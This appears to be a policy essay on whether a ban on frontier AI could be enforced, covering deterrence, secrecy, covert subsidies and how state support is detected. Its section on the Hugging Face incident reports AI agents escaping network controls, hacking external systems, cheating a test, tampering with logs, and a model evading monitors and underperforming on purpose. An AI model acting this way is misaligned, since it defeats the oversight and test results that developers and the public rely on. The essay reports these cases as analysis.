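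6. The threatened country can therefore still answer pressure on its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. The result depends on which side cares more, as well as on which is stronger.

A disarming strike that must destroy every weapon is less likely to succeed the more weapons there are. If each attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others, the chance of destroying them all is the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of the number of weapons.

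| Chance of destroying each target | Complete success against 50 targets | Against 200 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% |

Even with a 99.9 percent chance of success against each target, an attack on 200 targets leaves an almost one in five chance that at least one weapon survives. That figure assumes that failures are independent, which they would not be. A cyberattack can look more promising than missiles because one flaw in a shared command system might disable many weapons at once. But if the attacker were wrong about that flaw, all those weapons would still work. The AI might put the chance of success at 99.9 percent, but its government could not check that estimate against a trial.

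Several of Fearon's answers work only if the defender knows it needs them. A country that learned of a rival's project could add decoys and isolate its command systems more thoroughly. If the project were secret, the country might do neither in time. But nuclear powers already prepare for unpleasant surprises. Russia, for example, has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

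Another objection is that superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of, and Hendrycks and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" in their list. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would get around deterrence, although he regards anything like that as fanciful. His main answer is that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire such powers would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. So anyone who opposes a ban because a violator would become all-powerful has a strong reason to want the ban enforced.

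Fearon argues persuasively that a violator would be unlikely to conquer the United States or China. His argument applies less to a country with no nuclear weapons and no reliable nuclear ally, because a violator might dominate it without having to overcome a nuclear deterrent. He also accepts that AI could help a country seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power.

Governments might still act on the larger claim. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence and stability than what AI can actually do. One government might break a ban to pursue a decisive advantage that it could never have, and another might attack first to stop it from gaining that advantage.

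### Hiding a weapon or showing it

A country can't deter anyone with a weapon that nobody knows about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the problem this creates for weapons that depend on secrecy. Unlike a new tank, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy hears of it, because the enemy can repair the flaw. A government can say it has such a method without revealing how it works, but its opponent will probably think it is bluffing.

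During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the United States lost much of this ability and took years to recover some of it. East German intelligence sources describe another American programme, CANOPY WING, meant to interfere with Soviet command systems in the early 1980s. Green and Long think Washington hid it because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses in those systems fairly easily.

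Governments reveal their capabilities when they have less to lose by it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a later article by Green and Long, likewise finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it by other means and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

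A country could also disclose a military capability only in part, as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*. In the 1980s, for example, the United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false technical details. Holmes also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly, or not work at all, if its users never practise under realistic conditions.

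A secret AI project would face all of these difficulties, and a ban would add another. A country that revealed its AI would be admitting the breach, which would invite the sanctions, sabotage or military strikes threatened in the MIRI draft. A hidden AI could help with a surprise attack, but it could not deter an enemy or win concessions. A rival that did not know about the AI might start a crisis that the violator had expected the AI to prevent.

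Espionage avoids most of this conflict. A government that read its rivals' messages would benefit every day without announcing anything, and could blame human hackers if an intrusion were discovered. The advantage would be useful, and possibly considerable, but well short of the power to dictate terms.

An AI that finds software flaws also differs from the Cold War examples because it can look for another flaw if its owner reveals one and the enemy repairs it. A violator that no longer feared exposure would therefore have less reason to keep its AI secret than the Americans had with CANOPY WING. It might be most likely to reveal the AI during a crisis. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three situations in which states might choose to reveal secret weapons: when they want to avoid direct military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or make up for weakness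 on the battlefield. In any of these situations, other countries would learn of the breach when they had the least time to respond.

### Whether the violator endangers itself

MIRI's leaders doubt the assumption made so far, that a country violating the ban would control its AI. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so a country that built one would die along with everyone else. On this view, no government that understood the danger would want to cheat, just as North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons.

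The argument depends on what leaders believe. The page itself concedes that some might see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a reckless state might then go ahead. Let p be a leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, G the value to him of success and L the loss from catastrophe, both compared with keeping the ban. If he simply weighs the two, he goes ahead when

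(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, success has to be worth more than a nineteenth of L, the loss from catastrophe, to justify the risk. At 50 percent it has to be worth more than L, and at 95 percent, more than 19 times L. A leader who cares little about other people's deaths will also put a lower figure on L. And if he thinks a rival is secretly building the same thing, keeping the ban no longer protects him from the danger.

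A leader might also accept the warning about superintelligence but think it doesn't apply to him, because he wants only a better hacking system and plans to stop there. MIRI's argument is much weaker against such a project. This is a serious gap, because a useful advantage is the military gain best supported by evidence. But the leader could fail to stop in time, because it is hard to predict a new model's abilities before training it.

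Others may decide that the danger is real but manageable. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened the model's protections, and then concluded that these reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It may well have been right. A government could reach the same conclusion about a secret system, but far fewer people would be in a position to object.

MIRI relies on force to deter governments that don't believe the warning. It says a coalition of major powers could make cheating too dangerous for them, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The coalition would have to find a project before it could strike.

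### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the most relevant recent evidence about whether developers can control their models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems.

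METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents took part in the wider activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. Each was supposed to be working in its own closed environment. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

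OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside investigation was limited. Its three members spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

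Government testers can have security problems too. On 28 July, monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, an anonymity network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. A military project would have the same reason to do both.

None of this proves that superintelligence would kill everyone. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a good score on a test, and the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's later results are more encouraging. In simulations modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without those safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

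But Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. Its better behaviour in tests is therefore less reassuring.

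A covert project would have to manage these problems with a smaller staff and without outside investigators. It could isolate its computers more strictly than OpenAI did, but an AI meant for cyberattacks eventually has to reach foreign networks. If the AI went further than its operators intended, the victims might trace the attack to the project's secret data centre.

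## Why a government might hide its help to companies

A government that wanted forbidden AI would probably work through a company, since companies own most of the data centres. It would have to decide how much of its role to hide from other countries. Complete secrecy isn't always the best choice, because some of the gains from helping a company arise only if the company's rivals notice that it has become stronger.

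### What covert state support means

World Trade Organization rules define a subsidy as a government "financial contribution" that provides a benefit, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains. The definition also covers help that a government directs a private body to provide, according to ASEAN's *Subsidies (excluding export subsidies)*.

State support for a company is covert when the government hides the support's existence, size or purpose from other states. Suppose a government gives an AI company $3 billion. It could conceal the whole payment, announce only $1 billion of it, or announce the full sum but say the money is for medical AI when half of it pays for a forbidden training run. An auditor might find a concealed payment in the company's accounts. But if the government lied only about the purpose, the accounts could be correct, and the auditor would need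 to know what the company's chips were computing.

A government can more easily hide the real purpose of its help to companies because open state help is so common. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of more than 52,000 industrial policy measures in 75 countries since 2009. Governments introduced 2.5 times as many in 2025 as in an average year before the pandemic. Many also fail to report their subsidies to the WTO as required, and the chair of its subsidies committee expressed concern about this in April 2025, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains a central focus at subsidies committee discussions* (2025). Governments have a reason to leave things out of these reports, because the reports can become evidence in trade disputes. But IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform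 Initiatives, Concerns Persist over Poor* notes that countries with limited resources also struggle to keep up with reporting, so a missing report is weak evidence of a secret project.

Whether hidden help breaches the ban depends on what it pays for. A government that secretly paid for a training run above 10^24 FLOP would breach the MIRI draft. If it secretly paid for a chip factory that inspectors monitored, it might break trade rules, but the factory itself would be legal. The factory could still make a later breach faster, so hidden help for permitted work can be a form of hedging.

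A government hides help for forbidden work because discovery would expose the breach. When it hides help for permitted work, its reasons are mostly commercial, and economists have studied them since the 1980s.

### How an open subsidy can pay for itself

In 1985, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer published a model in which a subsidy lets one country take profits from another. Brander's *Strategic Trade Policy* (1995) surveys the model and its variants. In the basic version, a firm in country A and a firm in country B sell the same product in a third country. Both firms choose their output at the same time, and the price depends on their combined output.

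Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If firm A produces x units and firm B produces y, firm A's profit is (60 − x − y) × x. This is largest when x is half of 60 − y. Firm B follows the same rule, so each produces 20 units. The price is 60, and each firm makes a profit of 20 × 20 = 400.

Now country A openly pays its firm 15 for every unit, which reduces the firm's own cost to 25. Firm A's best output becomes half of 75 − y. Firm B can work this out and cuts its output because the price will be lower. The two rules now give 30 units for firm A and 15 for firm B, at a price of 55. Firm A earns 900, but 450 of that comes from taxpayers, so country A nets 450. Firm B's profit falls to 225.

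| Situation | Output of A | Output of B | Price | Country A nets | Country B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| A openly pays 15 a unit | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both openly pay 12 a unit | 24 | 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |
| A pays 15, and B doesn't know that A's cost has fallen | 27.5 | 20 | 52.5 | 344 | 250 |
| A pays 15, and B sees the low cost but not the state behind it | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |

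With these numbers, 15 is the best subsidy if only country A pays one. If both countries subsidise, the best rate for each is 12, and both are worse off than with no subsidies. Spencer and Brander, in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, reach a similar result for research subsidies, which are closer to the case of AI. Each country has a reason to pay them, but the producing countries together would do better with fewer.

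DeRemer (2022) points out that a subsidy war in this model makes the world as a whole better off, because buyers gain more from lower prices than the producing countries lose. The model therefore can't explain why importing countries would object to subsidies. In practice, these countries often have firms of their own to protect.

### What secrecy changes

Brander stresses that the subsidy itself is costly, and that the country gains only by changing the foreign firm's behavior. If firm B doesn't know that firm A's cost has fallen, it keeps producing 20 units. Firm A then produces 27.5, and the price falls to 52.5. Country A nets about 344, which is 56 less than if it had paid no subsidy. In this model, any subsidy that firm B never notices loses money, because firm A was already producing the best amount for its true cost.

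Firm B doesn't need to know who paid for firm A's lower costs, however. Its best output depends on what firm A will produce, so it would cut back just as much if firm A had halved its costs by hiring better engineers. If firm B sees the low costs but not the state support behind them, country A still nets 450, and other governments have less reason to retaliate. Country A's government therefore benefits from hiding its support while letting firm B see firm A's low costs.

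Retaliation can be expensive for the subsidizing country. Spencer (1988) notes in *Capital subsidies* that a tariff of $1 a unit cancels an export subsidy of $1 a unit. In the example, a tariff of 15 would return both firms to 20 units. Country A would still pay 300 in subsidies, but that money would now go to the foreign treasury, and Country A would net only 100.

Research on Chinese firms suggests that other governments do respond to subsidies with tariffs. A one-point rise in a firm's subsidy rate led to a two-point rise in the tariff it faced, according to Naked Capitalism's *Lessons from China Industrial Policy Works Even After Retaliation* (2025). VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO*, on the same research, adds that the tariffs offset part of the subsidies' benefits to revenue, employment and productivity. Because the offset was only partial, some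 governments might accept the tariffs and subsidise openly.

Others may also eventually discover the source of the help. Brander describes a 1993 analysis by Collie in which two governments face the same choice every year, and the threat of a subsidy war can keep both from subsidising. Suppose country A cheats and gains 50 a year until someone discovers the subsidy. Both countries then subsidise forever, and A loses 112 a year. If A values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, the subsidy has to stay hidden for at least 12 years for A to gain overall. A gain of this size is a poor reason to cheat unless the government is very good at hiding its help or cares little about the future.

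Firm B also has to believe that the low cost is real. An open subsidy helps, because a government's willingness to pay one can signal that its firm is efficient, as Collie and Hviid showed in another paper that Brander discusses. A firm with a hidden sponsor has to convince its rivals in other ways, most simply by selling a lot. If firm B reacted only to the previous year's sales, it would cut its output to 16.25 in the second year, and country A would already net about 447.

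### Commitments that nobody can see

Even an open subsidy works only if the government can't easily cancel it. Once firm B has cut its output to 15, country A would do better to withdraw the subsidy, let firm A produce 22.5 units, and net 506. If firm B expected this, it wouldn't cut its output. Governments can make subsidies harder to cancel by writing them into law. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade and industrial policies, cites the American CHIPS Act and its European counterpart as laws that lock in subsidies for years. A secret payment lacks this legal commitment, and a government could stop it without anyone abroad noticing.

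Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the problem arises even when the other side can see almost everything. The advantage of moving first disappears if there is even slight noise in what the second player observes. Suppose that firm B receives reports about country A's subsidy that are right 99 percent of the time:

- If firm B is certain that country A is subsidising, it dismisses any report to the contrary as a mistake and produces 15 units. Country A can then secretly pay nothing and net 506, so firm B was wrong to be certain.
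- If firm B is certain that country A is not subsidising, it dismisses any report of a subsidy and produces 20 units. Country A does best to pay nothing, so firm B was right.

Only the outcome without a subsidy is stable, and country A again nets 400. Firm B has no use for the reports, even though they are nearly perfect.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this holds only if both sides settle on one definite action. If they can also choose at random between actions, and the noise is small, there is another stable outcome in which the first mover keeps nearly all its advantage. Firm B then cannot be certain what country A has done, so it has a reason to pay attention to the reports.

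In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two predictions on 120 economics students, who played five rounds of a similar game for money. When 1 percent of the signals could be wrong, 13 of the 20 first movers tried to use their advantage in the first round, and 19 did so in the fifth. When 10 percent could be wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. This supports van Damme and Hurkens, though the students got full feedback after every round, which a government watching a secret programme would not.

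Observing the first mover may also be costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) finds that even a small observation cost can destroy the value of commitment as completely as if the first move were hidden, although the value returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. By contrast, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a stable outcome in which commitment keeps its full value even though the second player has to pay for better information. Pelosse studies contests, which resemble a research race more than a market does.

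Secret instructions to a company raise the same difficulty. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a hidden contract can't work as a commitment if everyone knows both that the two parties have the same preferences about income and effort and that some contract would solve the usual problems of supervising an agent. These are strict conditions, and a government and a company may well want different things. If they do, rivals might expect a state-backed company to behave aggressively without having seen its orders.

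A government can avoid much of the problem by paying for something large and hard to undo, such as a chip factory. Rivals don't need to know who paid for the finished factory to take it seriously, because they can see it and its owner is unlikely to leave it idle.

### Where AI differs from the model

AI companies learn from experience, which the example leaves out. Suppose firm A learns enough from making the 7.5 extra units under a secret subsidy to reduce its true cost permanently from 40 to 38. Once firm B has adjusted, firm A earns 455 a year without a subsidy. Country A recovers its loss of 56 in about a year and profits from then on, so a secret subsidy can pay even if nobody reacts to it at first.

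AI also has large fixed costs, since training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Suppose each firm had to spend 420 before it could sell anything. If both entered the market, each would lose 20, but one firm alone would make 480. A government could make its firm certain to enter by promising to cover any losses, and a rival that knew the firm was going to enter would stay out. As before, the rival needs to know that the firm is determined to enter, but doesn't need to know about the promise. If it knew neither, it might enter too, and both firms would lose money.

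Other changes to the model weaken the case for any subsidy. Brander notes that if new firms keep entering until nobody makes a profit, there is no profit to take from a rival. If firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities, the best policy in the standard version is to tax exports. The government also has to know its firm's costs, because the best subsidy is larger for a more efficient firm. This gives the firm a reason to exaggerate its efficiency, and a secret programme has fewer outsiders to check the firm's claims.

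Brander's survey leaves out military motives, which may matter more than profit. A government that wanted the AI for its armed forces would value the extra output for its own sake. In the example, the secret subsidy would be worth paying if each of the 7.5 extra units were worth more than 7.5 to the government. Military rivals may also respond to visible strength by building more, whereas firm B responds by producing less. Similarly, according to *Export Subsidies and Countervailing Duties Under Asymmetric Information*, an efficient firm that expects foreign tariffs has a reason to pass itself off as inefficient.

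A ban has this effect on all forbidden work. A government can't openly subsidise a prohibited training run without admitting the breach, and a company whose products were far better than the frozen systems would attract inspectors. The government would have to hide how good the products were as well as its own help. It would then be in country A's position when it nets 344, and would lose money unless learning, military value or later sales made up the difference.

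Permitted work that builds capacity fits the original model much better. A state-backed chip company could win foreign customers with low prices and claim that good engineering made them possible, while inspectors tracked every chip and found nothing wrong. Its competitors abroad might then cut production, as firm B does when it goes from 20 units to 15. If the government later left the agreement, rival countries would have fewer factories to restart their own development.

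## Forms of state help and how much of it outsiders can see

Governments can help a company in many ways besides paying it. Some forms of help appear in published accounts, while others leave almost no paper record but still show up in electricity use or staff movements. An inspector who looks only for payments could miss most of what a forbidden AI project needs.

### Money

A grant is usually the easiest form to trace, because the company has to record it. According to the OECD, which keeps a database of subsidies to large manufacturers, Italy has required companies to publish the state aid they receive since 2017, and American accounting standards have had a similar rule since 2021. Tax relief is harder to trace, because the accounts show how much tax a company paid, but an analyst must estimate what it would have paid under the ordinary rules. Only the tax office knows exactly which reliefs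 the company claimed.

The visible sign of a cheap loan is an unusually low interest rate. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of 1,000 owes 500 and pays 3 percent interest. If an ordinary bank would have charged 4 percent, the subsidy is 5 a year, or 0.5 percent of revenue. If the company was in poor shape and the bank would have charged 7 percent, the subsidy is 20, or 2 percent of revenue. The lender's files might show which rate is right, but outsiders have to guess. Their guess matters a great deal for China, where state banks issue most corporate loans at rates close to the official benchmark.

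When a state buys shares, its name normally appears in a company register. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) describes Shanghai Aishengna, which makes lithography machines of an older type than ASML's best. The company has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, so the reporter needed a confidential source to learn what it was making. But public corporate records list its capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and its two state-owned shareholders. Corporate and recruitment records also put it at the same address as a lithography start-up with links to the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

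Registers are less useful when a state owns a company through a chain of other companies, which the OECD notes can hide the real owner. Registers also don't show whether the state paid a fair price. A government that pays $500 million for shares worth $300 million has in effect given the company $200 million, but an outsider would have to value the company to find that out.

State investment is common in Chinese AI. The economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors used records of individual investments to compare government and private venture capital in the sector. They found that government funds invested in more parts of the country and chose firms that looked weaker before the investment. Private funds often invested in the same firms afterwards. A government could therefore attract a lot of private money with a small stake of its own, and measuring state support by that stake alone would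 miss this effect.

### Land, electricity and computing time

When a state provides a firm with cheap land, the deed and the building are evidence of the help. The local land office knows the price, and if it publishes land prices, outsiders can compare that price with those of similar plots.

A discount on electricity appears in the accounts of the power company, which the state may own. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour is worth about $26 million a year. The discount may be invisible from abroad, but the grid operator must know about the load to supply it. The OECD's *Industrial subsidies* lists subsidised energy among the forms of support that its database doesn't cover.

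A government can also lend a company chips or let it use a state computing centre. This may be the most valuable help for a forbidden project, and it need not involve payment. The 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. If such chips rent for $2 an hour each, that computing time is worth roughly $560,000, which would be easy to hide in a government budget. A run a thousand times larger would be worth about $560 million, or half a percent of the industrial subsidies the OECD counted in 2024.

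The same run would occupy 100,000 of these chips for nearly four months, so inspectors are far more likely to notice the chips than the money. They could check the operator's records of who used the chips and for how long at a declared site, but would first have to find the chips at an undeclared one.

### Data, designs and people

A government that lets a company use its files or camera footage may leave no financial trace, because copying data costs almost nothing, but there may be a contract. Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that worked for the police. Companies with contracts from forces that had many surveillance cameras, which gave them access to more data, went on to produce more commercial software than companies with contracts from forces that had few. The researchers could see the contracts because Chinese agencies publish many of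 them, but a government would be unlikely to advertise for bids on a secret project.

Stolen designs leave traces with the victim, such as signs of the thief in its computer logs or a former employee who now works for a competitor. Sometimes the product itself contains evidence. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese lithography machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. An engineer who examined the machine could recognise the lenses but might not learn how they got there.

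The state can second experts to a firm from the army, a university or another company. Their former colleagues notice that they have gone, and outsiders can look for job advertisements, patents, or specialists who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. If an AI researcher stopped publishing today, that would be weaker evidence, because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

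### Guaranteed purchases and lax enforcement

A state can promise to buy whatever a company produces, perhaps at a high price, or ask other companies to buy it. The state's own contract would appear in procurement records unless the buyer was a military or intelligence agency, in which case perhaps only a few officials and legislators would be allowed to see it. Competitors may notice that a company with no visible customers keeps hiring.

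Lax enforcement, in which the state fails to inspect a company or to punish it for breaking the rules, requires no government spending and may involve no documents. The best evidence often comes from victims. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, who then filed for bankruptcy. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports, citing court documents, that he continues to operate in Beijing with government support. Without a victim, outsiders would need to compare how officials treated similar companies, and a single case of leniency would prove little. Under a ban, a regulator could help a domestic AI company by accepting its reports without checking them, which is one reason the MIRI draft puts foreign inspectors at the sites.

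### What the subsidy figures measure

The OECD's MAGIC database covers about 525 large manufacturers in 15 sectors. For each one, analysts take government grants from company reports and estimate its tax relief and the benefit of its cheap loans. The advantage of starting from companies rather than government budgets is that the figures include help from towns, provinces and state banks as well as from the central government. It also means a multinational's figure can include subsidies from several countries.

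By this method, subsidies reached $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3 percent of the companies' revenue. Between 2005 and 2024, Chinese companies received three to eight times as much, relative to their revenue, as companies based in OECD countries. The OECD considers this a conservative estimate. It also attributes to subsidies about 22 percent of the market share that growing firms gained between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60 percent for Chinese firms.

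These are probably the best public figures on industrial subsidies, but they have large gaps on AI. The 15 sectors include semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, but not AI software or data centres. MAGIC also doesn't yet count shares that a state buys on generous terms, which some governments rely on to support chip companies. An earlier OECD study of the chip industry did count them, and found that Chinese companies had received 86 percent of all such investment among the firms surveyed (reported in TechNode, 2019).

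The database also does not record what a subsidy was for, as the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research group, points out. Under a ban, the purpose would often be the most important detail.

Estimates for China alone differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they answer different questions:

| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's earlier chip study, as reported by TechNode | SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, with cheap equity included | Over 40% of revenue |
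| OECD, chip companies in 2021 and 2022 | Grants, tax relief and cheap loans | Nearly 10% of revenue |
| OECD, all 15 sectors, 2005 to 2024 | The same three forms, for 147 Chinese firms | 2.4% of revenue |
| *Red Ink*, for 2019 | Industrial policy spending in the whole economy | At least 1.73% of GDP |
| IMF working paper of 2025 | Cash, tax relief, cheap credit and land | About 4% of GDP |

*Red Ink*, a 2022 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated the figure for the United States at 0.39 percent of GDP. The IMF paper, by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao, is a more recent attempt to estimate the national total. Neither can be compared directly with the OECD's percentages, which are shares of large manufacturers' revenue rather than of GDP.

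The 40 percent figure is correct for SMIC, which is heavily supported, but would be badly wrong as an average across companies. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* also finds large differences between chip companies. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which forms of help to include and what a company would have paid without them, as in the example of the loan.

*OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, a Pekingnology article on research by the Chinese think tank CF40, disputes the OECD's figures because they come from a small sample of 147 companies. Large companies may well receive more help than small ones, so the average for all Chinese manufacturers could be lower. But the sample matters less to an inspector, who would mainly care about the few companies able to train a frontier model.

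Published information is also getting scarcer. The OECD reports that many Chinese companies that used to list each government grant now give only a total under "other income". Three large state-owned aerospace and defence companies no longer put their financial statements online, so the OECD could not make an estimate for Chinese aerospace in 2024. Several Russian manufacturers have stopped publishing accounts since the invasion of Ukraine. Foreign governments can see that a company has stopped publishing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding weapons work, avoiding sanctions or trying to keep its subsidies out of trade disputes.

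Official reporting to the WTO is worse. By 30 October 2026, 73 members had submitted the subsidy reports due in June 2025 and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share of members reporting has fallen from 77 percent for 1995 to 44 percent. Some of the missing reports are only late, as the number outstanding fell from 117 in October 2025 to 100 by the following April. But 78 members had still not reported for 2023, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

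China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to an AI ban, both reported their subsidies to the WTO for 2025, but those reports may be incomplete. WTO members' reports have sometimes left out subsidies from provinces and cities because members disagree about what they have to include.

State-owned companies make state help even harder to see. The OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024) finds that they receive more subsidies than private competitors, relative to their size, and pass subsidies on by providing finance and materials at below-market prices. A state power company's discount to an AI firm might look like an ordinary deal between two businesses.

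### The lithography project in Shenzhen

A recent Chinese project shows how much a government can hide when it uses many of these forms at once. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on chips, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret, government-run project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

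Former ASML engineers had built it by taking apart and copying the company's technology. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinated companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers between them. It kept its own teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Some parts came from older ASML machines or from second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer.

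The project still left many traces, and anyone following the industry could tell that China was trying to build an EUV lithography machine. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. Government documents offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan to chip experts working abroad, and a state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. A team led by ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

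Outsiders didn't know how far the project had got. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, but the prototype was already running. He may still be right about a machine that can make chips commercially. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

When Reuters reported on the project, the government initiative it belonged to had been running for six years, but the finished prototype had existed for less than a year. The project became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters. Reuters relied mainly on two of them and confirmed parts of the account with others. Chinese authorities did not comment.

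Less than a year later, Chinese companies were discussing the subject openly. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment, according to a Russian technology site's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, also unveiled a prototype light source. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, asked South Korean specialists why anyone would advertise equipment so far from commercial use. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might be trying to persuade the United States to lift its export restrictions. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects face pressure to show results, and that publicity helps attract more money.

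The Shenzhen project broke no treaty, so China could admit to it with little harm to itself. Admitting to a forbidden training run would do more harm. The Shenzhen project also had to be kept secret even though it involved thousands of engineers and purchases from abroad. A training project might need fewer engineers and foreign purchases if the country already had the chips.

### Crypto AG

Western governments have hidden their role in a company for much longer. Crypto AG was a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought it through a law firm in Liechtenstein to conceal their ownership. The agencies had many of the machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought equipment from the firm, although the Soviet Union and China never did.

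The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Their ownership stayed secret for almost exactly fifty years, until The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published an investigation in February 2020 based on internal histories from both agencies.

People suspected Crypto AG long before there was proof. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that American intelligence had rigged the machines. Crypto AG denied it and kept selling them. A customer who examined a machine might have found the weakness, but could not have learned from it who owned the company.

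A search for subsidies would not have exposed Crypto AG either, because the firm made a profit, which the two agencies shared. Most employees believed that they worked for an ordinary Swiss business, so very few people could have given the secret away. In the lithography project, by contrast, every engineer knew roughly what they were there to make. A large training run probably falls in between, because the researchers need to know what the chips are computing but the technicians who keep the data centre cool don't.

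### Whether only one side would cheat

Many opponents of a ban expect one side to cheat more than the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement because it intends to break it. They say American companies would mostly obey the rules because American courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China would also gain from slowing its competitors, they add, because it is behind in models and chips. They compare the cheating they expect from China with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control.

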